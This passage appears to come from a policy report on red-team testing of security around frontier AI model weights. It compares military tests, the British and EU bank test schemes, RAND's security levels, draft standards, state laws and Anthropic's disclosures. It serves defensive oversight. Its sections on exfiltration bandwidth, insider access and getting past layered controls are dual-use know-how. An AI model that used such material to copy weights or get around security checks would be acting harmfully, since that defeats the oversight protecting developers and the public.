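DOT&E sometimes lacks the data to judge a system's resistance to cyber attack. Air Force testers spent much of 2024 on DCAPES, software for planning the deployment of people and equipment, but did not collect the data DOT&E needed. The Air Force still approved the software for full deployment that December. DOT&E also says it has too little data to judge how well the systems US Cyber Command uses for its own operations would withstand an attack, and it repeats recommendations from its two previous annual reports. A table that lists only the vulnerabilities found would make the systems in both cases look free of vulnerabilities, so an AI developer's records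 need a separate entry for "not tested".

Public access to the Pentagon's record has also become less certain. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, found that the Pentagon had removed the links to DOT&E's annual reports and described the removal as a way to strengthen operational security. The files were still on the website, and POGO published its own links to them. US law requires DOT&E to give Congress an unclassified report, which is more disclosure than most outsiders can expect from a private company.

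### Time to control

Time to control, the time from the start of a test attack until the testers control the target, is easy to understand and compare. But a Pentagon test official told GAO that it was not a useful measure of security, because an adversary prepared to spend months or years does not care whether a password takes a few hours or a few days to break. GAO kept its examples of these times, but only to show how easily the testers got in.

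The official is right about small differences, since a state attacker will hardly notice if a developer's time to control rises from an hour to a day. A rise from a day to a year would matter a great deal, because RAND's attacker classes differ in how long they can keep trying, from several days for an amateur to a year for a standard state operation. But tests that last a few weeks cannot measure a rise that large.

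The figure also depends on how the testers count their time. The two-person team's day amounts to two person-days if GAO means a working day, or three eight-hour person-days if the pair took turns around the clock. Neither figure includes any time spent studying the system beforehand. Testers who start with a user account or the design documents need less time, and active defenders may delay them by days. "Control" also needs a definition. For weight theft, the measured time should end when the testers can read the weights, which may happen long before they control the machines that hold them.

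The testers' skill is harder to record. If a developer's best testers leave and the next team takes three times as long to break in, the result improves even though the defences are the same. The Pentagon's staffing problems suggest this could happen. To compare results over several years, a developer could ask each new team to repeat an old attack on a preserved copy of the old system, which would show whether a change in results came from the team or the defences.

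Failed tests make it hard to calculate an average time to take control. Suppose one team takes control after 2 days, another takes control after 10, and a third gives up after 15. Averaging the two successes gives 6 days but leaves out the system's best result. Counting the third test as 15 days gives an average of 9, which is only a minimum because that team would have needed longer. The median is 10 days however long the third team would have needed, so it is safer to report the median, along with the number of tests that ended without control.

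Time to control also means little without knowing how long defenders take to notice and respond. If a team like the one GAO describes reached a weight store in a day, it would then need four and a half hours to copy two terabytes at one gigabit per second. Defenders as quick as those at the water utility CISA tested, who isolated infected machines within 20 minutes, could stop the copying before the team had taken a tenth of the weights. Where testers can work unnoticed for several weeks, they would have time to copy all the weights even if gaining control took ten days.

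## Threat-led tests of British and European banks

Financial regulators in Britain and the European Union have written the most detailed rules for simulated attacks. Testers attack a bank's live systems for about three months, and officials follow the test from the choice of targets to the repair plan. Banks have no frontier model weights, but the rules address a conflict of interest that an AI developer would also face, since the organisation under test normally hires the testers and hopes for a good result.

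Britain's scheme, CBEST, has run since 2014 under the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. In the EU, the ECB's TIBER-EU framework explains how to run such a test, but authorities adopt it voluntarily. The legal duty comes from the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a 2022 EU law on cyber attacks and computer failures in finance, whose Articles 26 and 27 cover threat-led tests. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), in force since July 2025, sets the detailed rules. A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025) reports that the ECB published a guide in November 2025 for the large banks that have to take the tests.

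### Choosing the bank and the targets

The EU rules cover the banks that matter most to the financial system, payment firms that handle more than €150 billion a year, clearing houses, the biggest exchanges and the largest insurers. An authority can exempt a firm whose risks do not justify a test. Article 26, reproduced in Springlex's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), requires a test at least every three years and lets the authority raise or lower that frequency. British regulators select firms as part of routine supervision and sometimes after an incident, and a firm can also ask for a test, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*.

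Banks cannot simply decline these tests if they suspect they would do badly. This avoids one reason to doubt CISA's results, which is that CISA tests infrastructure organisations only if they ask.

A bank could still try to leave its weakest systems out of the test. British regulators prevent this by naming the business services that the test must cover. The bank then proposes the systems behind each service, with reasons, and the two sides agree what the testers should try to do. The European Commission lets the bank choose, but the bank must list every critical function and justify each one it leaves out. The bank's board and the authority must both approve the list. An AI developer could do the same by listing every place that holds a copy of the weights, including machines owned by cloud companies, and justifying each one it leaves out.

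### Who knows about the test

In CBEST, only a small Control Group inside the bank knows that a test is under way. Its members are senior staff at the top of the chain for reporting security incidents, plus usually one expert for each system under test. Their position lets them hear when a defender raises the alarm and stop the response before it becomes a real crisis. The bank needs the regulator's approval to add or remove a member, and must report any suspected leak at once.

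The European Commission says the tests are kept secret because defenders who know about a test are more alert than usual, which changes the result. It requires the bank to consult the authority's test managers, who oversee the test, before telling any defender about it. Where possible, everyone involved refers to the test by a code name.

The Control Group has an interest in a good result, so regulators do not rely on it as their only source of information. Under the EU rules, the testers report at least weekly to both the bank's control team and the authority's test managers. The Commission also encourages authorities not to let test managers supervise the same bank during the test, partly so that the bank treats the test as a chance to learn. British regulators separate learning from supervision less sharply, since their teams include supervisors and they use the results to assess the bank's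 security.

### Who may attack

A bank could also make a test easier by hiring mediocre testers. The Commission therefore sets minimum qualifications:

| | Intelligence provider | External testers | Internal testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest team | A manager and one other | A manager and two others | A lead and two others |
| Experience | Five years for the manager, two for the other | Five years for the manager, two for each of the others | No fixed number of years, but everyone must have worked for the firm or its group's IT provider for the past 12 months |
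| The team's earlier assignments | Three | Five | No fixed number |
| References | Three | Five | None |

The intelligence provider is the outside firm that studies the bank before the attack. It may belong to the same company as the testers, but the two groups of staff must then work separately. Intelligence staff are not allowed to help defend the bank at the same time, because they could then be suggesting attacks for a test of their own defences.

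The bank checks the qualifications, but the authority can stop it from signing the contract. In exceptional circumstances, the bank may hire people who do not meet every requirement if it reduces the resulting risks and records how.

CBEST relies more on accreditation. The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* requires both the intelligence firm and the testing firm to hold the Bank's accreditation and employ people certified by CREST, a membership body for security companies. The guide also lists ways a bank might cheat: excluding vulnerable systems, warning the security team, altering the final reports, and pressing the testers for a positive result. Testing firms must tell the regulator if they suspect any of these. A firm with no other source of work might hesitate to report a paying client, though if it depends on its accreditation, it also has a reason to do so.

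Testers can also grow too familiar with a client. In the Bank of England's latest review of test results, *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025), the regulators strongly encourage banks to change testers between tests and promise closer scrutiny of those that don't. They say the change brings a greater variety of methods. CISA saw the opposite problem in SILENTSHIELD, where defenders had grown used to their own red teams' habits.

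Under the EU rules, banks may use their own staff as testers if the authority approves, but every third test needs external testers. A team that mixes internal and external testers counts as internal. A firm that tests every three years and uses its own staff whenever it can would therefore go nine years between fully external tests. That seems a long time for an AI developer, whose systems may change completely within two years.

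The minimum team is also small. Three people working full time for 12 weeks put in about 0.7 person-years, while the low end of RAND's upper bound for a crime syndicate (OC3) is about 2.5 person-years. A test can therefore meet every EU rule on staffing and duration with an effort well below OC3, let alone a state operation.

### Choosing the attack

The intelligence provider proposes scenarios that differ in attacker and methods and together cover every critical function in the test. The head of the bank's control team selects at least three, with advice from the testers and the authority. These rules make it harder for the bank to avoid the attackers it most fears, though the bank still makes the final selection.

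Together, the scenarios must threaten the availability of a service, the correctness of its data and the confidentiality of its secrets. All three matter to a bank, but an AI developer worried about theft would waste much of the test by copying this rule literally, because only one of its three scenarios would have to involve stealing anything. The developer could instead have all three scenarios try to steal the weights, one through an outside hacker, one through a compromised supplier and one through a dishonest employee.

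CBEST requires participants to discuss insider and supplier attacks in every test. For an insider attack, testers may use a real employee's profile and a working company device. At an AI company, this kind of test would show what a bribed researcher could reach, but not whether a researcher would accept the bribe. Physical attacks may fall outside a CBEST test, while the EU rules include physical break-ins among the skills testers should have.

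The CBEST guide also covers serious vulnerabilities found before the attack begins, a situation an AI developer is likely to face too. If the intelligence provider finds one, it must tell the bank, which may fix it. The testers can then act as though the vulnerability were still open, so that the early warning does not put them at a disadvantage, and the bank still learns what an attacker could have done after getting in. An AI developer would need to record that the testers' entry was simulated, because the repaired system did not actually let anyone in.

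### Twelve weeks, with help

The Commission sets a minimum of 12 weeks for the active attack, with more time for larger tests. The control team, the intelligence provider, the testers and the authority's test managers must agree on when it ends. A bank therefore can't call off the test just because the testers are getting close, but it may suspend the attack in exceptional circumstances, such as a risk of damage or disruption.

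CBEST has no fixed minimum length. Its testing phase lasts about 14 weeks, but that includes planning and review, so the attack itself is shorter. A whole assessment takes 9 to 12 months on average.

The 12-week minimum for the active phase can include time when the attackers and defenders work together. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) describes this as a last resort, allowed for a limited time when a test would otherwise have to end early. Anyone using the length of the active phase to measure effort therefore needs to know how many weeks of it were covert attack.

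A bank could also look strong by refusing leg-ups, so that the testers run out of time before they get in. To prevent this, the testers write possible leg-ups and their deadlines into the plan before the attack starts, and the control team must provide them promptly. The CBEST plan also sets out the conditions for requesting one. The regulator has to agree to each leg-up.

Suppose an AI developer's plan gives testers four weeks to break in from outside. If they fail, they receive an ordinary engineer's laptop, and if they are still stuck after eight weeks, they receive an account on the research cluster. If the team gets the laptop in week five and reaches the weights in week seven, the developer learns that the outer defences held against this team for four weeks and that someone with an engineer's access could reach the weights in about two weeks. Without the schedule, the developer might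 report only that the testers needed seven weeks, which doesn't measure either the outer defences or the protection against someone with an engineer's access.

At the end of a CBEST test, the testers also give an opinion on what else they could have achieved with more time and resources. This may be the most useful part of the results for judging what a state could do with a year instead of the test's 12 weeks. The testers probably want to be hired again, which could bias their opinion, so the developer should ask for their reasons.

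### Replay, repairs and the attestation

Testers and defenders must complete their replay within ten weeks of the end of the attack. They must also hold a joint exercise on weaknesses found in the test and, where relevant, on matters the testers could not try. This exercise became mandatory in TIBER-EU to match the EU law, according to A&O Shearman's *European Central Bank updates TIBER-EU framework to align with DORA RTS*. It can include a live attempt at a scenario the testers did not finish. If a covert attack on an AI developer never reached the last stage, the two teams could rehearse it in the exercise by copying a harmless file the size of the weights out of the network.

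The Commission also wants the repair plan that follows to give an expected completion date for each fix and the risk of not making it. British regulators follow the repairs for 6 to 12 months or longer, and the bank officially confirms when it has closed each action, which is weaker evidence than a retest. The 2025 review advises firms to go further and check whether their fixes work in practice and reduce their exposure.

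Finally, the authority issues an attestation, which helps a bank operating in several countries to have one test recognised in all of them. The model wording in the ECB's *TIBER-EU Attestation Guidance* (2025) confirms that the bank took part and that the test met the framework's requirements. DORA's version must also include the dates, the functions covered, the length of the active phase, whether the bank used internal testers, and a list of the documents the authority examined. One entry is for whether the bank used "Article 5(3)" of the regulation, a paragraph that does not exist. The drafters probably meant the exception for less qualified testers.

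An attestation does not have to include whether the testers reached their flags, whether they had help or whether anyone noticed them. Those details go into a separate summary for the authority. A bank could therefore hold the same attestation whether its testers reached all their flags or none. If an AI developer announced that it had completed such a test and held an attestation, outsiders would learn that the test was serious, but not how secure the weights were.

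### What the British tests found

The 2025 CBEST review covers 13 assessments of banks, insurers, asset managers and market infrastructure. The testers most often imitated capable state groups, organised criminals and malicious insiders. Their common methods were attacking through suppliers, deceiving employees and misusing an insider's access.

Many of the weaknesses were basic:

- Systems lacked security updates, or staff had configured them inconsistently.
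- Passwords were weak, and employees kept them in spreadsheets and open shared folders.
- Ordinary, administrator and service accounts had more access than they needed.
- Firms had not separated important systems from the rest of the network, or development systems from live ones.
- Alarms were poorly tuned, and some firms failed to notice data leaving.
- Helpdesks did little or nothing to check who was calling.

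Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reports that the criminal group Scattered Spider has persuaded IT helpdesk staff to reset passwords and the second login factors that are supposed to protect an account when a password leaks.

These findings resemble CISA's, although the banks work under much stricter supervision than most of the organisations CISA tests. Two of the findings matter especially for weight theft. Researchers at an AI developer need to experiment with models that also serve customers, so poor separation between development and live systems could give an intruder two routes to the same weights. A developer that relies on spotting a very large outgoing transfer also depends on the kind of monitoring that failed in some of these tests.

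The regulators also counted 469 successful "tactics", or about 36 per assessment. This count is hard to use because they do not give the number of unsuccessful attempts, and a small step counts the same as a decisive one. A longer test would also probably produce a higher count against the same defences.

The review is less selective than CISA's advisories because the Bank analyses all the assessments in a given period. But the published text omits the share of firms that had each weakness, the number of flags the testers reached and the time the defenders took to respond. Readers can tell that the weaknesses recur, but not how often testers succeed.

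Firms also scored their own ability to gather and use intelligence about attackers, and the scores exceeded their targets in every area. These scores were more positive than the test results, but the two are compatible, since a firm can understand its attackers well and still leave passwords in a spreadsheet. The difference suggests that an AI developer's rating of its own security team would be a poor substitute for a simulated attack on its systems.

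American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* quotes the regulators as still finding gaps in "foundational" defences more than a decade after CBEST began. These gaps are not enough to conclude that testing does not work, because the regulators test different firms in different years and each firm keeps changing its systems. Settling the question would require comparing the same bank's results across tests, which outsiders cannot do because the findings are anonymous.

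A commentator quoted in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* also criticizes these tests as "limited point in time assessments". He recommends adding automated checks and continuous monitoring of repairs. The EU's minimum schedule supports his point, since 12 weeks of attack every three years cover about 8 percent of the time. During the other 92 percent, a developer could be using a new storage system that no tester has seen.

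### Themes instead of scores

British regulators publish common themes from CBEST tests but no results for named firms. Until 2023, they shared CBEST results only with the firms that took part, according to Linklaters' *Cyber focus UK regulators publish 2023 CBEST findings* (2023). The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST Thematic* (2023) explains that the regulators widened the release so that other firms would look for the same weaknesses, alert their executives and give their auditors something to check.

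One argument against publishing more is that the test reports would help a real attacker. The Bank makes firms remove names, internet addresses and system details even from the copies they send to the regulator.

Comparing scores would also be misleading, because each bank faces different scenarios and receives different help. A bank that chose an easy test could outrank a better defended one that chose a hard test. Publishing a ranking would give every bank a stronger reason to choose the easy test. The regulators do not state these last two arguments, but their rules against manipulation suggest that they take the temptation to choose easy tests seriously.

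The Bank of England states in its guide that the test is not pass or fail, and the ECB says the same of TIBER-EU. A bank may not get its attestation if it doesn't follow the procedure, but it does not fail because the testers got in. A bad result still has consequences, because supervisors read it and track the repairs.

### What an AI developer could copy

A developer could adopt most of the test procedure now. It could appoint a small control team, hire separate firms for threat intelligence and for the attack, plan leg-ups in advance, simulate vulnerabilities that it has already fixed, and ask the testers what they could have done with another year. It could also hire a CBEST-accredited testing firm from the register that CREST publishes. Such a firm would know how to attack a company without causing an outage, though it might know little about training clusters.

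The checks on the developer's honesty are harder to copy. In the banking tests, the regulator can reject the list of targets, refuse the choice of testers, insist that the attack continue and follow the repairs for a year. A developer could give an outside auditor some of these rights by contract, and have the testers report directly to the auditor. But unlike a bank, which cannot dismiss its regulator, the developer could decline to renew the contract after an unwelcome result.

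TIBER-EU could be a starting point for public oversight. The ECB gives telecommunications and utilities as examples of other sectors that could take part, so an authority could invite an AI developer to join without writing a new framework. TIBER-EU alone would not let the authority compel a developer to join.

Thematic reports would work less well for AI developers. Thirteen anonymous firms are hard to identify among Britain's many banks, insurers and exchanges. But there are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so insiders, and probably attackers, could work out which three a report described. A supervisor might have to publish less detail than the Bank of England does, or wait several years until the developers had fixed the weaknesses and the report could do less harm.

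## What AI security standards and rules ask of testing

EU law requires large banks to let testers attack their live systems, and an authority oversees each test. Requirements for AI developers are looser. RAND's benchmarks are advice, a proposed standard for the highest security level is still a draft, and the EU's code of practice for AI developers is voluntary. Three US states have laws on protecting model weights, but none requires a simulated attack. These documents differ on whether a developer must run a test, achieve a particular result, fix the problems testers find, and disclose the outcome.

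### RAND's tests, level by level

RAND lists testing measures for each security level, and every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Who tests | Attacker to imitate | How often | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | The developer's own security staff | None named | At least once a year | Not specified |
| SL2 | An accredited outside firm; the developer's staff also run phishing drills | Opportunistic outsiders | Before the developer considers the system secure | Not specified |
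| SL3 | The developer's staff and an elite outside team | Crime syndicates and insiders | Continuously for staff; no interval for the outside team | Design documents, code, employee logins and whatever else the team needs |
| SL4 | The same, but the outside team must have a record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services | Standard state operations | Continuously for the interfaces to the weights | For some tests, a start on the server that holds the weights |
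| SL5 | The same, plus a dedicated team looking for zero-days | Top-priority state operations | No interval | Not specified beyond SL4 |

RAND's requirements for how often to test are loose. At SL2, an outside firm has to test the system only once, so a developer could pass, rebuild its storage and still meet the benchmark. SL3 requires testing by an elite team but sets no interval, so the tests could be a month or five years apart. RAND also wants that team to have "significant funding" but doesn't name a sum. A sensible starting figure would be $1 million, the most that RAND's description of OC3 allows the attacker.

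SL4 adds tests of exfiltration. Software placed next to the weights continually tries to copy itself and contact a machine on the internet. Human testers start on the server that holds the weights and look for creative ways to get data out, and the developer is expected to close the routes they find. If the software makes no contact for months, the network could be sealed or the software could be broken. A developer could find out which by occasionally opening a path on purpose.

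RAND comes closest to requiring a particular test result in its rule on independent security layers. The rule calls for two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, each of which should hold even if an attacker has completely defeated all the others. Testers attack each layer separately, and if any layer fails, RAND counts the whole system's security as having failed.

RAND acknowledges that the benchmarks are uncertain. Its experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed over details at SL3. At SL4 and SL5, they disagreed about whether the measures would work at all. Some thought the SL3 benchmark would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. It suggests using a benchmark to identify a developer whose security consistently falls short of what experts expect.

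### A draft standard for SL5

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has no control for red-team exercises. It is the first draft of a standard from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft adapts controls from a NIST catalogue of security measures and covers only those that take years to prepare, such as buildings and specialised chips. This may be why it leaves out red-team exercises, which a developer can arrange in months. A later version is supposed to build on the US government's existing requirements for sensitive systems.

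The draft does contain several narrower testing requirements:

- The developer must test whether data can leave the protected network, at a frequency it chooses itself.
- Suppliers must test their products after the design stage, produce evidence of the results and correct the flaws they find.
- Before accepting AI accelerators, the chips that run the models, the developer must check a sample. The chips have to keep the host computer out of protected memory, prove their identity and reject unsigned firmware.

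The chip check has a definite result because it tests whether a chip rejects unsigned firmware. It should catch a feature that fails on every chip, but it is much less likely to catch tampering with only some chips. The draft doesn't specify how many chips to sample. If an attacker had altered one chip in a thousand, a random sample of 100 would contain no altered chips about 90 percent of the time.

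The company's chief security officer or site manager certifies that its buildings meet the standard, and nobody outside the company has to confirm it. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. Self-certification would also create the conflict of interest that the banking rules try to control.

### Attackers whose methods are secret

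Hired testers cannot copy an OC5 attacker's secret methods, and Thiergart and colleagues do not propose that testers try. Their proposal relies mainly on limiting what any method could achieve. The weights stay in isolated "Weight Enclaves", and hardware limits how fast data can leave. This limit is meant to prevent theft even if nobody notices the attempt.

A developer can test a limit on outgoing data without knowing how an attacker would get in. It could give testers control of a machine inside the enclave, have them send out as much harmless data as possible and measure the flow. The draft lets only approved, signed code run there, so the developer would first have to sign the testers' software. The test would therefore skip the defence against unauthorised code, which needs its own test.

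Choosing the limit is harder than testing it, and the draft doesn't give a number. RAND warns that a thief might not need a full copy, because models still work fairly well when each weight is reduced to 4 bits, and even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. If a two-terabyte model uses 16 bits per weight, a quarter of a 4-bit copy is only 125 gigabytes. Sending that at one megabit per second would take about 12 days, compared with 185 days for the full model. Under RAND's suggested ceiling for SL4, 5 percent of the size of the weights per year, it would take 15 months. The testers' target should therefore be the 125 gigabytes rather than the full model.

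Limiting network traffic does not stop someone from stealing a drive or bribing an employee to help carry one out. Thiergart and colleagues include other controls for these threats, such as requiring at least two authorised people to be present in the most sensitive areas. But they doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough to stop the most capable states without government help.

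RAND's independent layers offer a second way to prepare for secret methods. Testers cannot reproduce an unknown attack on the first layer, but the developer can assume it worked, give them the access it would have produced, and have them attack the second layer. If a state had an even chance of defeating each layer, it would get through two layers 25 percent of the time, four layers 6 percent and eight 0.4 percent. Those figures hold only if the layers fail independently. One administrator with access to all eight could defeat them together, and testing the layers one at a time would not reveal this.

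The most direct approach is to use testers who know the secret methods. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, published a proposal for quarterly exercises led by the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA. The testers would use zero-days, physical break-ins and insider logins, and developers would have to fix critical findings quickly. Such exercises would come closer to an OC5 attack than anything a developer could buy. But using a zero-day risks exposing it, so the agencies might save their best ones for real operations. If the testers failed, the developer would need to know whether they had held anything back, and the agencies might not be willing to say.

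### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that develop general-purpose AI models. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to meet the Act's safety and security duties for the models that pose the greatest risks. The code is voluntary, and developers may comply in other ways (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

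A developer that signs the code must define a security goal that names the attackers its protections are meant to stop. These must include non-state outsiders, insiders and any other attackers the developer expects, given what its models can do now and will probably be able to do later. Because the code does not list states separately, a developer could try to leave them out by arguing that it does not expect them to attack, though this would be hard to defend for one of the world's most capable models.

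ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers* describes three testing duties. Developers must have regular, independent external security reviews, conduct frequent red-teaming to check network and physical access and find gaps, and offer competitive rewards to people who report flaws in their network software. These tests are supposed to show whether the protections work as intended. But the wording doesn't define "frequent", so one developer could red-team monthly and another yearly. It also doesn't specify how long a test should last or whether the testers should try to reach the weights.

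Developers must also send a report on risks and mitigations to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises them, before they put a model on the market. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* adds that they must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. The European Commission's power to request information and recall models was due to begin on 2 August 2026. The AI Office, but not the public, can therefore ask how a red-team exercise went, even if the developer's first report left out the details.

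### Three state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Their requirements are nearly identical, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that in Illinois the framework must cover how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer. The laws let developers choose their own security measures, including any tests.

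Only Illinois also requires an annual audit by an independent third party. The requirement applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). It begins on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) reports that developers will have to publish the results.

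Latham & Watkins describe the audit as a compliance audit, which suggests that the auditor will mainly compare what the developer does with what its framework promises, rather than simulate an attack. If a framework promises that an outside team will attack the weight store every year and that staff will fix critical flaws within 30 days, the auditor can check both promises. If a framework promises only "strong security testing", almost any test would satisfy it. The law could therefore make developers more cautious about promising anything specific.

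Two other provisions limit this problem a little. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the change and a justification within 30 days, so it cannot drop a promise to test without disclosing it. In *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), Cooley also expects audits to examine whether a developer's processes work as intended. An auditor who takes that seriously would ask to see the red team's reports as well as proof that it was hired.

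Illinois requires developers to report unauthorised access to model weights within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to life, according to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*. Access by hired testers is presumably authorised, so a developer would not have to report that its red team had reached the weights. It would have to report a real intruder's access to the weights if the testers discovered it.

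### What each text requires

| Text | Must a test take place? | Must it reach a result? | Must findings be fixed? | Who learns the results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's benchmarks (advice) | Yes, by outsiders from SL2 | From SL3, each security layer must hold | Yes for exfiltration routes at SL4; general duty to patch from SL2 | Nobody outside, by default |
| SL5 draft (voluntary) | Exfiltration tests, supplier tests and chip checks | Yes for chips; data limits must make theft infeasible | Yes for flaws that suppliers find | Suppliers must produce evidence; no publication |
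| EU code (voluntary) | Yes, reviews and red-teaming | No set test result, but protections must meet the developer's own goal | Only as far as the goal requires | The AI Office receives a report on mitigations |
| California and New York | No | No | No specific duty | The public sees the framework, which need not include test results |
| Illinois | An audit, but no simulated attack | No set result for attacks | No specific duty for attack findings | The public sees the audit results |

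None of these texts requires a developer to publish how far a red team got. The only public results will come from the Illinois audits, and those could confirm that a developer ran the exercise it promised but omit that the testers reached the weights.

### Does a required exercise measure anything?

A rule that requires an exercise but no particular result can end up measuring how much testing a developer does rather than how well it protects its weights. A developer could satisfy such a rule even if excellent testers managed to steal its weights every year. At the weapon programme that fixed only 1 of 20 known vulnerabilities, the number of tests would have risen from one to two while an attacker's chances hardly changed.

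Requiring that testers fail to reach the weights would encourage developers to choose easy tests, just as publishing a ranking of banks by their test results would encourage banks to do so.

Requiring a particular test result works better for parts of a system that a tester can measure directly, such as the SL5 draft's chip checks and the limit on outgoing data. A regulator could cap the amount of data that leaves the enclave in a day and send someone to measure it. Resistance to a state attacker can't be measured in a comparable way, because a test can only try some of the methods a state might use.

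One argument for flexible wording is RAND's warning that a very prescriptive framework can draw an organisation's attention away from its own weaknesses and towards a fixed list. Developers store and use weights in different ways, so an exercise designed around one company's data centre may miss the cloud copies that matter most at another. Testing methods also go out of date quickly. A law that specified a red-team exercise in 2024 might have fixed its scope before anyone knew which attacks would matter in 2028. With wording such as "frequent red-teaming", a regulator can expect more each year without new legislation.

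The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) took this approach. It contained no key performance indicators, which would have set measurable targets for the commitments, and said the final version was not expected to have any. Instead, it strengthened the reporting commitments. This makes sense if the AI Office has people who can judge a red-team report and are willing to tell a developer that its test was too easy. Without them, each developer decides what counts as frequent testing and, as RAND also warns, a company can follow a very flexible framework and remain insecure.

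Flexible wording is easiest to justify for the choice of attacks, because a fixed list would soon be out of date. It is harder to justify for the schedule and follow-up. A rule could leave the methods to the testers and still require an exercise by an outside team every year, a retest of serious findings within 90 days and a full report to the supervisor, including any help given to the testers ("leg-ups"). Developers would gain little by making the test easier to pass, since they would not be penalized if the testers succeeded. They would, however, have to explain why a flaw from the previous year's report was still unfixed.

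## What AI developers disclose about tests of their weight security

No law yet requires an AI developer to publish how far a red team got, so outsiders depend on what developers choose to disclose. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a useful main case because it has published its own security standard, an account of how it tried to meet that standard, and reports on the remaining risks. It describes its defences at some length in these documents and mentions that testers attack them, but reveals very little about the results.

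### A clause about testers

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger protections for more capable models. Anthropic designed its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The protections address both misuse by customers and theft. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) quotes the requirements then in force for each. To meet the security requirement, the company had to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

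The security standard covered testing under audits. It required Anthropic to develop plans for assessing its security programme and sharing the findings with management. Anthropic expected this to include periodic, broadly scoped and independent testing by expert red-teamers who were renowned in the industry and had won recognition in competitions. The clause did not specify how often or how long they should test, or what access they should start with, and it did not ask them to try to reach the weights. It also did not require a good result, so Anthropic could have complied even if a test went very badly, provided it shared the findings with management.

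The misuse half of the standard required red-teaming to show that attackers with realistic resources were highly unlikely to consistently get dangerous help from the model. For weight theft, Anthropic had to judge whether its weights were highly protected, but the standard did not require a red-team result to support that judgement.

The version history of Anthropic's policy (2026) lists more concrete plans from October 2024, which the company called non-binding. Outside testers would simulate attacks by insiders and through compromised software suppliers. The company also planned to test the physical security of its premises and to plant fake model weights to reveal intruders. CISA's red teams attacked only over the network, so results from these exercises would cover routes that those teams did not test.

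### The activation report

Anthropic activated the ASL-3 protections in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not determined that the model needed them and described the step as a precaution. The security figures it published measure effort. Anthropic had added more than 100 controls, and 5.2 percent of its employees worked in security or related roles, near the low end of the 5 to 10 percent that the standard anticipated.

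Anthropic reported that it had used red-team exercises to simulate attacks and find oversights in its controls, and that outside auditors had made "important suggestions" about an early design. It promised to keep working with "world-class" penetration testers and to bring in outside experts more often. It did not disclose how many exercises had taken place, whether any team had reached the weights, or what the oversights were.

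Anthropic acknowledged that its limits on outgoing data were preliminary, and expected that they would eventually make it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed. It also said staff were still reducing the "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. A competent tester would look for these first, because an attacker can use any machine a rule misses. Outsiders would therefore have learned more from the number of exceptions than from the number of controls.

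The company also held certifications such as SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, for which independent auditors examine a firm's security controls. These are useful evidence that a firm has a security programme and follows its own procedures. Like the attestation a bank receives after a threat-led test, they do not show whether a determined intruder would break in.

### Which attackers count

In the same month, Anthropic narrowed the standard in what it describes as a minor revision. Until 14 May 2025 the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

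The change matters for anyone designing a test, because "sophisticated" here refers to access rather than skill. Anthropic's definition includes any insider who has lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. An ordinary researcher who can request an hour on such a system would therefore be a sophisticated insider. RAND's third security level is supposed to stop insiders as well as crime syndicates, so ASL-3 is narrower in this respect.

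The standard also excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten non-state groups with comparable resources. It covered criminal groups, corporate spies, and states using broad, untargeted methods. A test that imitated a crime syndicate could therefore help show whether Anthropic met its standard.

Anthropic's explanation for excluding state attackers has changed. In the 2025 standard, it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase these attackers' ability to do harm. By February 2026, its *Risk Report* (2026) stated instead that stopping such attackers required security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved".

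### Ten controls and no test result

The February report was the first under a rewritten policy. Anthropic had found the earlier standards' specific lists of required controls "overly rigid" and dropped some of their features, but kept the ASL-3 name and the broad aim. An appendix on weight security names ten notable controls. For each one, the last column of this table gives a question that testers could answer with a simulated attack.

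| Control | Purpose, according to Anthropic | What testers could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing bandwidth | Make copying terabytes slower and easier to detect | How much harmless data can they send out before someone stops them? |
| Two-person approval | Prevent one compromised account from opening the weights | Will a colleague approve a plausible false request? |
| Approved software only | Block malware on employees' devices | How far can they get using only approved programs? |
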